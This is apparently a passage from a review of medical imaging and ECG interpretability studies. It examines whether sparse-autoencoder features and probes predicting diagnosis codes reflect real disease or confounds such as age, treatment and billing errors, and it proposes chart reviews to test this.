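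Codes may also have influenced the image features from the start, because Merlin, the image model, was trained on CT scans paired with radiology reports and diagnosis codes. The models for reports and lab results had no comparable training on codes.

| Source of the features | Features | Share of feature–outcome pairs with an association |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans | 343 | 4.65% |
| Lab results | 627 | 1.53% |
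| Radiology reports | 3,315 | 0.18% |

Merlin's training on codes could explain part of the gap, but so could other differences. For instance, features from the reports were more specific, so many may have been active in too few patients to reach such a strict threshold. Repeating the analysis with an image model trained without codes would help separate these explanations.

### Features compared with codes as predictors

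If the features only reproduced the diagnosis codes in a patient's record, those codes should predict later codes at least as well. Holland and colleagues tested this by replacing the features with phecodes from each patient's history. The phecodes produced 15,274 associations, more than three times as many as the features, because they covered the whole medical record. But their median odds ratio was lower, at 1.33, and a smaller share replicated (49.1% among the other Stanford patients and 63.9% at the community hospital).

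This is evidence that the features contain something the codes leave out. A feature can be stronger in a patient with more advanced cirrhosis, for example, whereas a cirrhosis code is either present or absent. But the two sets of associations covered different conditions, so the comparison is not entirely even. In a smaller comparison of features with matching phecodes across 21 outcomes, 64.8% of the feature associations and 54.8% of the phecode associations held up, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.062). All the outcomes were also codes, so a better predictor could be better at predicting either the disease or who receives the diagnosis.

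### Findings missing from the radiology reports

The claim that radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the high-risk image features is based on an indirect test. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the reports for 20 scans that strongly activated a feature and 20 that did not, and described the difference. It then used that description to sort new reports into the two groups. Holland and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of the new reports correctly, and 52.5% of the image features met that threshold.

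A feature can fail this test because radiologists don't mention what it detects. It can also fail because it responds to several unrelated things, which Holland and colleagues say was true of some features, or because Gemini missed the pattern. The true share of undocumented findings could therefore be well below half.

The evidence was better for one feature, I76, which was associated with later codes for pneumonia and sepsis. Radiologists looked at the scans that activated it and saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the reports had not consistently mentioned. Because staff rarely write this finding down, I76 is unlikely to be following the written record. This is some of the study's best evidence against a paperwork explanation, though it does not show that the sepsis codes are right.

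### One phrase for twenty diagnoses

A scan can give a model clues about a patient's age, hospital and treatment. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) cites a hip-fracture classifier whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 once researchers matched patients on personal characteristics and hospital processes. Wu and colleagues wanted to know what similar classifiers rely on to predict diagnosis codes from CT scans.

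Researchers collected 376,194 short findings from radiology reports and turned each into a vector. They used a model trained on scans and reports from 38,317 patients to measure how well each finding matched a new scan, and represented the scan as a weighted sum of the findings' vectors. They then trained a probe for each of 221 phecodes. Because the probe's weights lie in the same space as the findings' vectors, they could rank the findings by how closely each vector aligned with the probe's weights.

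The probes had an average AUC of 0.709 on 2,612 scans of blood vessels in the lungs, compared with 0.662 for probes on an existing CT model. But only 97 different findings ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. A phrase about calcium in the walls of the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcium builds up with age, so these probes may mostly have been estimating the patient's age. For cancer that had spread, the top findings were surgical drains, stents and earlier operations, which are signs of treatment.

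The researchers next trained new probes using only findings that clinicians would consider relevant. They did this for 86 diagnoses.

| Findings available to the probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| All 376,194 | 0.741 |
| Relevant ones only, with a median of 1,744 | 0.751 |

The restricted probes scored higher for 55 diagnoses and lower for 31. Two probes can therefore match the codes equally well while weighting very different findings, and the AUC does not show which one relies on medically relevant evidence.

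Wu, Witschey and colleagues point out that a finding that aligns with a probe has not necessarily affected the prediction for any particular patient. Restricting the vocabulary also does not guarantee that information about age has been removed, because the same image model still measures how well each permitted finding matches the scan. Comparing scans from patients of the same age, with and without the diagnosis, would be a better test. The study supports a claim about which findings align with coded diagnoses, but the researchers note that no one had confirmed those diagnoses by reviewing the patients' cases.

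### Heart tracings checked against measurements

For some features, the model's input already contains the fact the researcher wants to check. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and software can measure the width of a particular wave from the recording. *CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) used such measurements to study a model of ECGs. The researchers trained an SAE with 8,192 features on about 150,000 recordings and tested it on about 15,000 from other patients.

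For each concept, they reported the AUC of the single best feature and of the best individual unit in the original model.

| Reference | Best SAE feature | Best original unit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 diagnosis labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Abnormal wave measurements | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Luck explains very little of the gap, even though the SAE had more chances at a high score, with 8,192 features against 768 units. For a concept present in 1% of the test recordings, the best of 8,192 useless features would reach an AUC of about 0.59 by chance, and the best of 768 would reach about 0.58.

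In a second, less even comparison, a probe on all the SAE features predicted the 16 diagnoses with an AUC of 0.946, compared with 0.929 for a probe on the original activations. The researchers used each SAE feature's highest value during the recording but averaged the original activations. Averaging could hide an abnormal heartbeat, which may last less than a second, so part of the improvement may come from this difference instead of from the SAE.

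The wave measurements strongly support a claim such as "this feature detects a widened wave", because the claim is about the recording, which payment rules cannot affect. The measurements and the feature can still share errors, for instance if electrical noise causes errors in both the software and the model. A claim that a feature detects a past heart attack needs further support, since the recording is only one piece of evidence about the patient.

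Duan and colleagues also applied the unchanged SAE to PTB-XL, a separate collection of ECGs labeled by cardiologists, and found overlapping concepts and similar performance in predicting diagnoses. These labels do not depend on what a hospital billed, although cardiologists sometimes misread ECGs and work from the same recordings as the model. To name the features, the researchers gave a language model only pieces of the recordings and summaries of when and where each feature was active, with no written reports. In *Glyph*, by contrast, the names of image features came from radiology reports.

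### Which results a chart review could change most

A review of charts would matter most where codes are unreliable and the claim is about patients.

| Result | What reviewers would need to check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Swollen bowel predicts later sepsis codes (Holland and colleagues) | Who developed sepsis, including patients without the code | Could be large in either direction |
| I87 predicts 96 different diagnoses (Holland and colleagues) | Whether patients developed more disease or only received more codes | Could be large |
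| Cirrhosis predicts later liver cancer codes (Holland and colleagues) | Whether the cancer was already present at the scan | Association likely to remain, but the timing may change |
| Probes using relevant findings match the codes as well as unrestricted ones (Wu, Witschey and colleagues) | Which patients had the coded condition | Could show that one type of probe is better |
| A feature detects abnormal waves (Duan and colleagues) | The measurements on the recording | Probably small |
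| Removing a feature lowers a predicted code (Wu, Wu and Sun) | Nothing in the patients' charts | None |

Errors in sepsis codes can make a model's improvement look smaller or larger than it is. When Holland and colleagues added ten features to a model based on published risk markers, its AUC for later sepsis rose from 0.673 to 0.706. If the codes' errors were independent of both models and as frequent as in the running example, the true gain would be about 0.05 rather than the measured 0.03. If the features partly predict which patients doctors will suspect of having sepsis, the true gain could be less than 0.03, or even zero.

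For these outcomes, reviewers would have to read up to four years of each patient's records to establish when the disease began, which takes far longer than reviewing one hospital stay. Holland and colleagues suggest that clinicians do this with the help of automated searches of the notes. A first review could cover one outcome, such as sepsis, and sample patients by whether I76 was active and whether they later received the code. The team has released its trained SAEs, so another hospital could calculate the features for its own scans and compare them with its own charts.
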